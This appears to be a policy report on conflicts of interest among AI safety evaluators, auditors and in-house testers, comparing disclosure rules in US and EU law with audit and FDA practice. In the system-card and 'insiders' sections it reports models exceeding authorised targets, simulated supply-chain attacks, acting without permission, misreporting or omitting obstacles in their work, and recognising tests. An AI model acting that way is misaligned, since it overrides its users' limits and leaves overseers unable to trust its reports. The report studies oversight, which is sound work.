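| Co-sourced | The chief audit executive runs the programme and brings in outside specialists | It combines inside knowledge with outside expertise and looks more independent | Responsibilities can become unclear, and sharing information safely takes careful planning |
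| Outsourced | An outside firm, with an employee as its contact | It is quick to set up, and the firm has experience of auditing other companies | The firm knows less about the company, needs more sensitive information to leave it, and may also sell it consulting |

Gomez and colleagues think co-sourcing offers the best balance. They point to METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, in which METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses about detailed assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets but made METR's conclusions depend on the candour of Anthropic's staff. An outside specialist who cannot check the staff's answers does less to offset their conflicts of interest.

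An in-house team could reduce self-review with a cooling-off period, which Gomez and colleagues borrow from banking supervision. A safety researcher who moved into internal audit would have to wait before auditing controls she had helped design. That could be difficult at an AI company because few people understand both auditing and frontier models. A company can also change its approach over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and by 2024 had brought most of the work in-house.

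No frontier developer is publicly known to have a full internal audit function of this kind. Schuett found none in the public information available in 2024, though he acknowledged that companies might have one without disclosing it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues also named none, and they found little evidence that existing checks covered a company's governance as a whole. Schuett suggested that Anthropic's stress-testing team, which reviewed the company's sabotage report, could be a model for some of the technical work. OpenAI had announced a Safety Advisory Group, but Schuett could not yet tell whether it would manage the company's risks as a whole, let alone audit how well others managed them.

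Two developments could change this. Many frontier developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. The code lets companies choose who does the assessing. Anthropic's listing may also encourage it to set up an internal audit team, which is standard at listed companies, but that team could cover only the accounts unless the board asked it to examine safety tests.

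The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He also warns that senior managers can capture an internal audit team and that its value depends on its members' ability. Reporting to the board would not remove the financial conflict either. A chief audit executive paid partly in shares could lose as much from a delay as Lena could. Gomez and colleagues therefore want internal auditors insulated from incentives tied to developing or releasing models.

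### Disclosure in system cards

A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. In it, employees describe the tests and rate the risks of their own employer's product. They also choose which tests to run and which results to emphasise, so a card can be misleading even if every number in it is correct.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much the choice of test can matter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra the company's "most aligned model". In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found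 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. The tests were different, so both results can be correct, and the gap does not prove that OpenAI's staff were biased. Someone who read only the announcement would still have formed too favourable a view of how well Astra stays within limits.

Company staff also publish results that make their products look worse. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI reported in its safety card that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had both reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. In early tests, both were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust.

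A note in every card that its writers work for the developer and own shares in it would soon become boilerplate. A more useful disclosure would cover whether the people who rated a safeguard had built it, whether anyone's bonus depended on the launch date, and who made the final decision. The most informative disclosure would be whether any assessor disagreed with the published rating, because that could reveal a concern that managers had overruled.

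### Disclosure in research papers

Much of the debate about AI safety takes place in research papers, whose authors may have ties less obvious than a job at an AI company. In July 2026 two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, published an open letter asking all philosophy journals to require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. In UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor says that connections between industry and philosophy have grown greatly in the past five years.

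Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) quotes the letter's list of ties that should be disclosed. The financial ties include employment, consultancy, grants and investments in relevant companies. The others include past affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with company employees. The list would be particularly useful for researchers who have left an AI company, because their papers may name only a university even when they still own shares in their former employer.

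About 170 people had signed by the time O'Connor and Callender (2026) explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. They argue that a company can skew a field without corrupting a single paper, by paying for honest work on convenient questions. A soft-drink maker, for instance, might fund research on how exercise affects health. Disclosure in one paper would not reveal this strategy, but disclosures across hundreds of papers could show which questions a company was funding.

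O'Connor and Callender say that norms for disclosing conflicts are "basically non-existent" in philosophy. *Philosophy of Science* is an exception, since its publishing ethics page requires every author to submit a declaration of competing interests. A *Journal of Philosophy* staff member replied to their post that the journal would consider the letter before reopening submissions.

The most detailed criticism comes from Victor Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*. Kumar is enthusiastic about AI, says he has taken no money from the industry, and supports disclosure of funding. He agrees that readers of a philosophy paper can check the argument but can't tell why the author chose that question or dealt so quickly with a strong objection. But he objects to requiring authors to disclose close personal relationships, to applying the rule to papers they have already published, and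 to retracting papers over a missing disclosure.

Kumar also thinks the letter focuses on the wrong source of bias. He argues that most work in AI ethics is critical of AI, partly because critical papers are easier to publish and partly because AI threatens academics' own work and status. He thinks a few industry-funded enthusiasts make the field more balanced. Callender replied that a small number of biased researchers can have a large influence, as a handful did by promoting doubt about climate change. Kumar may be right about academics' incentives, but that is not a reason to leave out company ties. A consulting contract helps readers distinguish one author from another, which an incentive shared by nearly everyone in the field cannot do.

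Others worry that disclosure may lead to further restrictions. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, has no objection to disclosing it but asked whether journals might later refuse to review work by people like him. Callender answered that the letter advocates transparency, although he personally thinks cutting ties is justified in some cases, such as tobacco. Kumar doubts that everyone who signed will stop at disclosure if they consider AI as harmful as tobacco or oil.

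Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, is more concerned about the paperwork. He asks whether an author should report a conference trip if the organisers paid for travel, and says he could not work out who sponsored all his trips over the past 20 years. O'Connor replied that the burden is no reason to overlook industry's attempts to influence the field. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested that authors keep a public register of their interests and link to it from each paper. Authors would not have to repeat the same information, and readers could see how an author's ties had changed over time.

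### When insiders report bad news

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the company's own researchers raised safety concerns during testing. The model sometimes carried out tasks without asking permission, tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other respects but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

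These researchers had the usual conflicts of company staff, yet OpenAI cancelled the release of a flagship product shortly before launch because of their findings. This is good evidence that employment does not always silence safety staff and that managers sometimes listen to them. OpenAI was also competing hard with Anthropic for business customers, so the cancellation probably hurt it commercially.

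However, some commercial pressure favored shelving the model. Customers have their own reasons to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman had endorsed calls for slower development earlier that month. Researchers would have a harder time stopping a model that worked well for customers but endangered other people. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Such cases could be rare because few models have failed so badly, or because most warnings don't stop a release.

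OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae reports that, according to the safety card, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles it had met when reporting on its work, and that OpenAI was investigating why. This resembles one of the faults that had led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reason to consider the fault less serious this time, but outsiders would need comparable results for both models to know whether the model had improved or the company had relaxed its standard.

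## What the law requires auditors and companies to disclose

The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois do not yet require any outside evaluator to disclose a conflict of interest. California and Illinois have passed rules on auditors, but these do not apply until 2028 and 2029. The European Union already has stricter rules in force, although it wrote the strictest for social networks and search engines.

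Some of these laws forbid auditors from having certain ties. Others require auditors to tell a regulator about their ties, or require someone to publish them. A law that bars a tie doesn't necessarily require anyone to disclose it, so the regulator may never learn that an auditor has broken the rule.

### Laws that leave disclosure to the developer

California's main law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), regulates developers, not their auditors. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate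 Frontier AI* notes that under both laws developers describe their own policies, and that neither law requires an audit.

A developer could therefore comply by reporting that Accenture had tested its model, without adding that Accenture also sells the model to clients. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer might break that rule if it called an evaluator "independent" while knowing that the evaluator owned shares in the developer, but it could avoid this risk by leaving out the word.

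### Laws that bar ties but do not publish them

California's AB 1405 is much more specific about which ties are unacceptable. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit is covered if it assesses controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the framework required by SB 53 would probably be covered, even though SB 53 doesn't require the audit. An open-ended study of a model's behavior, like much of the work planned at OpenAI, probably wouldn't be.

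A registered auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not by itself disqualify the auditor. The auditor also may not check its own work, such as a safeguard it designed or operated for the client. It must exclude from the audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for what the audit covers.

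Individual auditors may not look for a job with the client while they are working on the audit. An earlier version would also have stopped them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted text lets them apply as soon as the audit is over.

To register under AB 1405, an auditor gives its name, contact details, certifications, the California laws it audits under, and a short description of its services and the procedures it follows. The state will publish these details, which do not include the auditor's owners, funders, other contracts with clients or conflicts of interest. The auditor must also sign a statement that each audit complied with AB 1405, which implies that it met the independence rules, but it gives this statement to the client, who would already know about a conflict such as a consulting contract between them.

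Enforcement therefore depends on someone reporting the auditor. The agency may then investigate, and it can remove the auditor from the registry after a warning and a chance to fix the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general, but AB 1405 itself sets no fine. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long had detailed rules on independence, so this is not necessarily a loophole, but two firms with the same ties to the same developer could face different rules.

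New York City has an older, narrower rule. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias. The city's rules bar anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool from serving as the auditor. They also bar anyone who, during the audit, has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer must publish a summary of the results but doesn't have to disclose the auditor's ties.

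The EU's AI Act imposes stricter limits on "notified bodies", the organisations that national governments authorise to check certain high-risk AI systems, such as some facial recognition systems, before companies sell them. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the system's provider, anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and the provider's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not help design or market high-risk AI systems, or do anything else that could compromise their judgement, and the Act names consultancy in particular.

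The rule on competitors covers a conflict that many other rules miss, which is that an assessor with shares in a rival has a reason to be too harsh. It would be hard to apply to frontier AI. AVERI, for example, accepts computing credits from six competing companies. The rule does not affect AVERI, because AVERI is not a notified body and notified bodies do not check general-purpose models as such.

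Under the EU AI Act, a notified body has to document how it protects its impartiality and show its records to the national authority on request. It does not have to publish a list of its ties. A body that fails to meet the independence requirements can lose its status and be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act is the only law covered here that sets a fine for an assessor's own lack of independence.

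### Laws that require disclosure to a regulator

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, the same day as AB 1405. It lets auditors apply to become state-designated independent verification organisations. Designation could help them win clients, but the law does not require any developer to hire a designated auditor. The Government Operations Agency must publish the designation criteria by 1 January 2028.

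Under the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has to consider whether applicants identify and manage conflicts of interest and whether they are free of the assessed company's control. Applicants may charge market rates if payment does not depend on the result, but they should have no "operational or management dependence" on the company. The text does not list financial dependence, so an organisation that earned all its income from one developer would not automatically fail. The agency would have to decide whether the income affected the organisation's judgement.

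Applicants must give the agency enough information to judge them against these criteria. Those designated send annual reports to the agency and the Legislature, starting a year or more after designation, that describe any changes in governance or funding that bear on their independence. If an organisation's funding stays the same, its reports need not mention it, so a reader would need the original application to know who pays the organisation. Organisations may also redact trade secrets if they explain why. The agency must have procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take into account conflicts of interest and false statements in required disclosures. SB 813 does not provide for fines.

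An earlier version of the bill required applicants to audit their own independence from the industry, including the make-up of their boards and their sources of funding, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law leaves such details to the agency. BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that the bill had few objective minimum qualifications and left "substantial questions" about how the agency would judge applicants. BSA's members have an interest in avoiding audits, and the group also argued that lawmakers should first decide whether independent verification was necessary. Even so, evaluators cannot yet tell which ties they will have to declare.

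Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They are exempt in some cases, such as when the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or when they searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The code treats evaluators as independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and if the developer does not control their conclusions.

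A developer that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains its choice of evaluator in a report to the European Commission's AI Office and includes any evaluators' reports it can share. The explanation covers the evaluators' qualifications, and the code has no separate form for declaring their interests. Signing is voluntary, and breaking the code is not an offence in itself. A developer that does not follow it must still show that it meets the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Breaches of those duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

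### Laws that require publication

Illinois will require conflicts of interest to appear in a public audit report under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act goes further than the California and New York laws by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough to be covered, whichever is later.

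The report must name everyone who worked on the audit. It must also describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts and "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved". Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. So if an auditor's partner worked for the developer, the public should be able to read about it.

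This wording covers people more clearly than it covers organisations. If an audit firm relied on the developer for free computing power, but nobody on the team benefited personally, the firm could argue that it only had to describe its procedures. Such organisational ties are among the most important in frontier AI.

Developers can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but they must describe and justify what they remove. A developer would find it hard to defend hiding an auditor's shareholding on most of these grounds, although privacy law might sometimes justify removing a name.

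Illinois also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". If the phrase means only shares and loans, a firm could audit a developer while selling it consulting services. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets the Act as barring any financial interest except payment for the audit, which would probably rule out consulting contracts.

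The text gives McDermott some support. If "financial interest" covered only ownership, Illinois lawmakers would have had little reason to say that developers may pay their auditors. But they may have included the sentence about payment mainly to ban payments that depend on the audit's result. Until a court or the state settles the question, a cautious developer would avoid hiring its own consultants as auditors.

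Under the Act, only the attorney general can sue, and only the developer can be fined, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor who hides a conflict can't be fined under the Act, though fraud or contract law might apply. The developer could still be liable for publishing a report that lacked required information, so it has good reason to ask auditors about their ties before hiring them.

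From January 2027, large developers must also tell the state's emergency management agency, in a separate filing, who owns 5% or more of the company. For publicly traded companies, the threshold is 50%. The filing could reveal that an audit firm holds a large stake in a private developer, but it would omit almost all shareholders of a publicly traded one.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit report must include a declaration of the auditor's interests. The company must send the report to its national regulator and the European Commission, and publish it within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version.

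Under the same article, an auditor must not have provided the company with non-audit services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to provide any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company under the article for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. It can also request information directly from auditors and fine them up to 1% of their income or turnover for incorrect answers. The article leaves a gap for AI safety because it covers a model only as part of a sufficiently large platform or search engine.

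| Rule | Who must disclose what | To whom and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | The developer reports how far outside evaluators were involved, but not their conflicts | The public, when it releases a model | Up to $1 million per violation for the developer |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As under SB 53 | The public, when it releases a model | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer |
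| AB 1405 (from January 2029) | The auditor gives registration details, but not conflicts | The state agency, which publishes them; updates within 90 days | Removal from the registry and possible referral to the attorney general |
| SB 813 (criteria due by January 2028) | The verification organisation reports changes in funding and governance that affect its independence | The state agency and Legislature, every year | Loss of designation |
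| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | The auditor lists its staff's conflicts in the audit report, which the developer publishes | The public, attorney general and emergency management agency, within 30 days of the developer receiving the report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer |
| Local Law 144 (in force) | The employer summarises the bias audit, but not the auditor's conflicts | The public, before it uses the tool | Up to $500 at first, then up to $1,500, for the employer |
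| EU AI Act, notified bodies | The notified body shows how it protects its impartiality | The national authority, on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and loss of status |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The developer explains its choice of evaluator | The AI Office, in its report on the model | None for breaking the code itself |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 (in force) | The auditor declares its interests in the audit report, which the platform publishes | The Commission and national regulator on completion; the public within three months | Up to 6% of turnover for the platform |

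### What the laws require of in-house safety staff

None of these rules requires an individual safety researcher to declare a conflict of interest. Lena, the tester with $2 million in unvested shares, could assess her employer's new model without disclosing those shares to regulators or the public. Securities law made Anthropic disclose its founders' holdings when it filed to sell shares, but it does not require the same of an ordinary researcher.

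Illinois defines "covered employees" as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include Lena. The Act protects these employees when they report dangers but does not require them to disclose their own interests.

Outside auditors in Illinois will have to assess a developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. An auditor could use this assessment to criticise a company whose launch managers also approve its safety tests. It is uncertain whether auditors will do so, because the Act does not mention the pay or shareholdings of safety staff.

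The EU code comes closer to addressing conflicts of interest. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include giving staff who assess systemic risks appropriate incentives and enough independence to do so without bias. A company could follow this advice by ensuring that these employees' bonuses do not depend on the launch date. But the code does not require them to declare their financial interests, or the company to disclose those interests to the public.

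The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to keep their compliance officers independent of operational work and to have the head of compliance report directly to the company's management body. Applying the same rules to safety teams at frontier developers would protect their independence better than the current laws do, although team members could still own shares in the company.

### Proposals and promises that are not law

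The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would introduce national rules but is not binding law. Representative Jay Obernolte and five colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could become part of a larger bill ready for a floor vote in December. The Senate and the president would still have to approve it.

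The bill would require a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. It has the same ban on a "financial interest," again without defining the term, and the same requirement that the public report list conflicts among the audit staff. A developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

The largest developers would need a second check by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The department would have 180 days after enactment to write rules on conflicts of interest. Verification organisations would have to report their sources of funding and examine their staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. Their subcontractors would face the same rules on conflicts.

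At least every six months, the organisation would send its assessment to the department and the developer at the same time. A senior official would have to certify that the organisation was "free from conflicts of interest", as the department's rules define them. This differs from a duty to list conflicts. A broad definition might leave few qualified evaluators able to sign, while a narrow one could let an organisation truthfully certify that it had no conflicts despite ties that readers would want to know about.

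The bill also refers to independence from the AI industry as a whole, not just from the client. An organisation that took free computing power from several developers might fail that test even if it did not depend on any one of them. Saxena reports that, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Federal rules could therefore replace the Illinois disclosures before those disclosures begin or soon after.

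The White House accord is not law either, so a signatory would face no legal penalty under it for choosing an auditor with a conflict of interest. The accord has some use as a public commitment, because journalists and investors can ask signatories who their auditors are and what other work they pay those auditors to do.

California may go further. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group of experts to make recommendations in November 2026 on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Such standards could cover conflicts of interest, but the group can only advise, so any new requirement would need further action by the state.

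### An auditor with a consulting contract

Suppose Halden, a firm with no licensed accountants, earns $1 million a year for auditing a large AI developer's safety framework. It also has a $4 million contract to improve the developer's billing system. The audit fee does not depend on the result, but Halden might lose the consulting work if its report is critical.

The table also includes a second version, in which the $4 million pays Halden to design the safety controls it later audits. Local Law 144 and the rules for notified bodies would not cover an audit of a safety framework, so in those rows Halden audits a hiring tool or a high-risk system made by the same developer. In the row for the Digital Services Act, the developer also runs a very large platform.

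| Rule | If Halden works on billing | If Halden designed the controls or system it audits | Who would learn of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Allowed | Allowed | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers it |
| AB 1405 | Probably barred, because a contract worth four times the audit fee could reasonably be expected to impair independence | Barred | AB 1405 does not require Halden to declare it |
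| SB 813 | Halden could lose its designation, depending on the agency's criteria | The same, with stronger grounds for refusal | The state agency, if it asks for such contracts or if new funding must go in the annual report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Barred on McDermott's reading; allowed if "financial interest" means only ownership | The same | The public, if the contract gives someone on the audit team a conflict |
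| Local Law 144 | Probably allowed, unless it counts as a financial interest in the developer | Barred | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Probably barred | Barred | The national authority, if it asks |
| EU code of practice | Depends on how much Halden relies on the income | The same, although the self-review would make independence harder to claim | Possibly the AI Office |
| Digital Services Act | Not covered by the ban on related services, but the general ban on conflicts may apply | Barred from the audit for 12 months after the work ends | The public, through the declaration of interests |
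| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same uncertainty as in Illinois for the annual audit; federal rules would decide for a licensed organisation | The same | The Commerce Department, and the public if it affects the audit staff |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No legal bar | No legal bar | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers it |

Halden could lose a billing contract worth $4 million a year, yet several of the rules would allow it to do the audit or leave the answer unclear. The Digital Services Act is the most useful of these rules to an outside reader. Even if the regulator accepted Halden as the auditor, the declaration of interests should mention the contract, so readers could decide how much to trust the report.

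Halden could try to avoid the Illinois ban by moving the consulting to a sister company. The ban applies to a financial interest held by "the third party" that does the audit, and it does not mention the auditor's affiliates. Their shared owner would still lose money if a critical audit ended the consulting contract. AB 1405 would deal with this arrangement better, because it covers any business or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

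## How a disclosure is made and what it should contain

A full disclosure procedure has seven steps. The evaluator lists its ties, decides which are large enough to matter, and declares those. Someone else judges the declaration and, if necessary, acts to reduce the effect of a tie. The evaluator then publishes the result and keeps it up to date. AI evaluators are still working out how to do this, but auditors and drug companies in the United States have followed similar procedures for many years.

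The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. Its Rule 3526, in *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*, requires an audit firm to describe its relationships with a client to the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts. The federal regulation *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (21 CFR Part 54, 1998) requires a company seeking Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug to report the financial interests of its clinical investigators, the people who treated or assessed patients in the drug's trials.

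### Deciding which ties count

Rule 3526 sets no dollar threshold. Auditors must list every relationship that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence", including those with the client's individual directors and senior executives. The rule also covers relationships held by the audit firm's affiliates, such as its parent company and subsidiaries. It would probably cover the sister company that Halden, the audit firm in the earlier example, might use to get around the Illinois ban on financial interests.

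Part 54 mostly uses dollar thresholds to decide which interests must be disclosed. An investigator's shares in a listed drug company count if they are worth more than $50,000. A stake in an unlisted company counts whatever its size, because it has no public price. Consulting fees, free equipment and other payments for anything except running the trials count above $25,000. A patent on the drug always counts, and so does any pay that could be higher if the results are good. The interests of a spouse or dependent child count as the investigator's own.

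In 1994 the FDA proposed a payment threshold of $5,000, much lower than the final $25,000, according to The Gray Sheet's *Clinical investigator financial disclosure final rule sets $25,000 payment, $50,000 equity threshold*. A higher threshold reduces paperwork but leaves more ties unreported. An investigator with $45,000 in shares and $20,000 in consulting fees falls below both limits, so the company doesn't have to report her ties, which total $65,000. An auditor with similar ties could not rely on such a limit and would have to judge for itself what a reasonable person might think.

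A combination of the two approaches would probably work best for AI evaluators. Dollar thresholds are useful for cash and shares, and the drug rule's treatment of unlisted companies suits the AI industry because many developers are unlisted. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some evaluators will come from AI companies and may have to wait before they can sell their shares. Free computing is similar to the free equipment that Part 54 counts as a payment. But no dollar threshold would catch a close friendship or an evaluator's need to be given access again, so evaluators also need a general question like the auditors' one.

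Part 54 requires much less disclosure about a drug company's own employees. The company has to tell the FDA which investigators it employs, but not what shares they own. The FDA can tell from the job alone that an investigator has a conflict, but not whether she owns $1,000 or $1 million in shares.

### Declaring a tie, or the lack of one

An audit firm must make its first declaration in writing before it accepts the job, while the client can still easily choose someone else. The firm must also discuss with the audit committee how each declared relationship could affect its independence, and keep a record of the discussion.

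In drug trials, the sponsoring company must collect investigators' financial details before letting them take part, according to the University of Kentucky's *FDA Conflict of Interest Policies*. When the company later applies for approval, it must account for every investigator who was not an employee. It uses Form 3455 to list any interests the rule covers, and Form 3454 to certify that the remaining investigators have none. The chief financial officer or another responsible official signs Form 3454.

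If the company tried and failed to get an investigator's details, it must say so and explain why. The FDA may refuse to accept an application that omits this information.

If an AI evaluation doesn't mention funding, readers can't tell whether the evaluator worked for free or forgot to mention a fee. Certifying that there is nothing to report, as on Form 3454, removes that doubt and makes a named official responsible for the answer.

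### Judging the declaration and reducing the effect

An audit firm first assesses its own independence, and at least once a year it must confirm to the audit committee in writing that it is independent. The test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the firm capable of impartial judgement. A firm automatically fails this test if any of its fees from the client depend on a particular result, or if it designed the financial controls it is auditing.

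Audit firms sometimes discover that they have already broken an independence rule. PCAOB staff issued guidance on this in 2019, after firms asked for help and inspectors found problems with what firms were telling audit committees. *Audit Committees* (2019) explains that, under the guidance, the firm has to summarise for the committee each violation that existed during the year. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Offers Guidance on Communications to Audit Committees Related to Independence* (2019) adds that the firm and the committee each have to decide whether the audit can continue. The committee's second opinion is not fully detached, since replacing an auditor mid-year would be expensive and embarrassing for the company.

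The FDA is better placed to judge because it works for neither the investigator nor the company. It can consider how large the interest is and how much it would grow if the drug were approved. An investigator with $200,000 in shares of a small company that has only one drug could make a lot of money from a good result. The same holding in a huge company with dozens of drugs would barely change in value.

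The FDA also looks at whether the trial's design would have limited any bias. It is less worried if many investigators took part and most had nothing to disclose, or if the trial was "blinded", so that the people assessing patients did not know who had received the drug. It is also reassured if the measurements were objective, or if someone other than the investigator with the interest took them. When the company discloses an interest, it has to describe on the same form any steps it took to reduce bias, which lets the FDA consider the two together.

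If the FDA still has serious doubts, it can audit the investigator's data, ask for a new analysis, ask for another study or disregard the original one. Suppose ten doctors test a drug and one owns shares in the company. The FDA could ask the company to recalculate the results without her patients. Her shares matter much less if the drug still appears to work, but if the benefit disappears, the FDA has good reason to ask for another trial.

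AI evaluators could do something similar at a fraction of the cost. If a team member owns shares in the developer, a colleague with no ties could score the same model outputs without seeing her scores. This wouldn't help if her shares had influenced which tests the team ran, so someone without a conflict would also need to review the test plan.

### Publishing and updating

Neither Rule 3526 nor Part 54 itself requires anyone to publish these declarations. Investors rely on the audit committee to read them, and patients rely on the FDA. Most AI evaluators have no equivalent body to read theirs. Their declarations usually go to the developer, which already knows what it pays the evaluator, or to the public. Publication is therefore more important in AI than in audit or drug trials, at least until a regulator starts to examine evaluators' ties to developers.

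Audit firms update their declarations at least once a year but must stay independent throughout the engagement. Drug investigators must promptly report relevant changes during the study and for a year after it ends. The extra year makes it harder for a company to reward a favourable result with a consulting contract after the trial. Koivula and Tlaie have a similar concern about AI evaluators who later take jobs at companies they have assessed.

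Drug companies must also keep the financial records behind their declarations for two years after approval, and FDA officials can inspect and copy them. Without these records, a regulator who suspected a false declaration years later would have little to check it against.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practice

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, is the closest thing AI evaluators have to a common procedure. NPR describes it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" with a list of questions for evaluators to answer about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Several evaluation organisations have adopted it.

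SecureBio helped write AEF-1. Its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how SecureBio meets the standard in five areas: access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and sensitive information.

SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money. It promises to disclose which applies in every public report, so when it takes no money, readers get something like the drug companies' certificate of no interests. It never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it does not let AI developers control its work through its finances or its organisation. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any other potential conflicts relevant to an assessment.

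SecureBio's other commitments limit how a developer could use any influence it had. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls what its public reports say. Developers see the reports before publication to point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it makes the model look bad. SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone cause harm, and consults academics, civil society groups and governments about some of these decisions. If it removes something, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

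The auditor also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where it can, so that the developer can't present the auditor's findings out of context. Readers can then check a system card written by the developer's own staff against the auditor's account.

SecureBio's commitments are stronger on declaring ties than on having someone else judge them. SecureBio decides which of its other ties are relevant, whereas an audit firm has to discuss its ties with the client's directors and a drug company has to satisfy the FDA. SecureBio could also keep its promise on funding by disclosing that a developer had paid it but not how much. It promises to correct reports when it finds errors or changes its mind, and it could use those corrections to report new ties, such as a tester joining the developer soon after an assessment.

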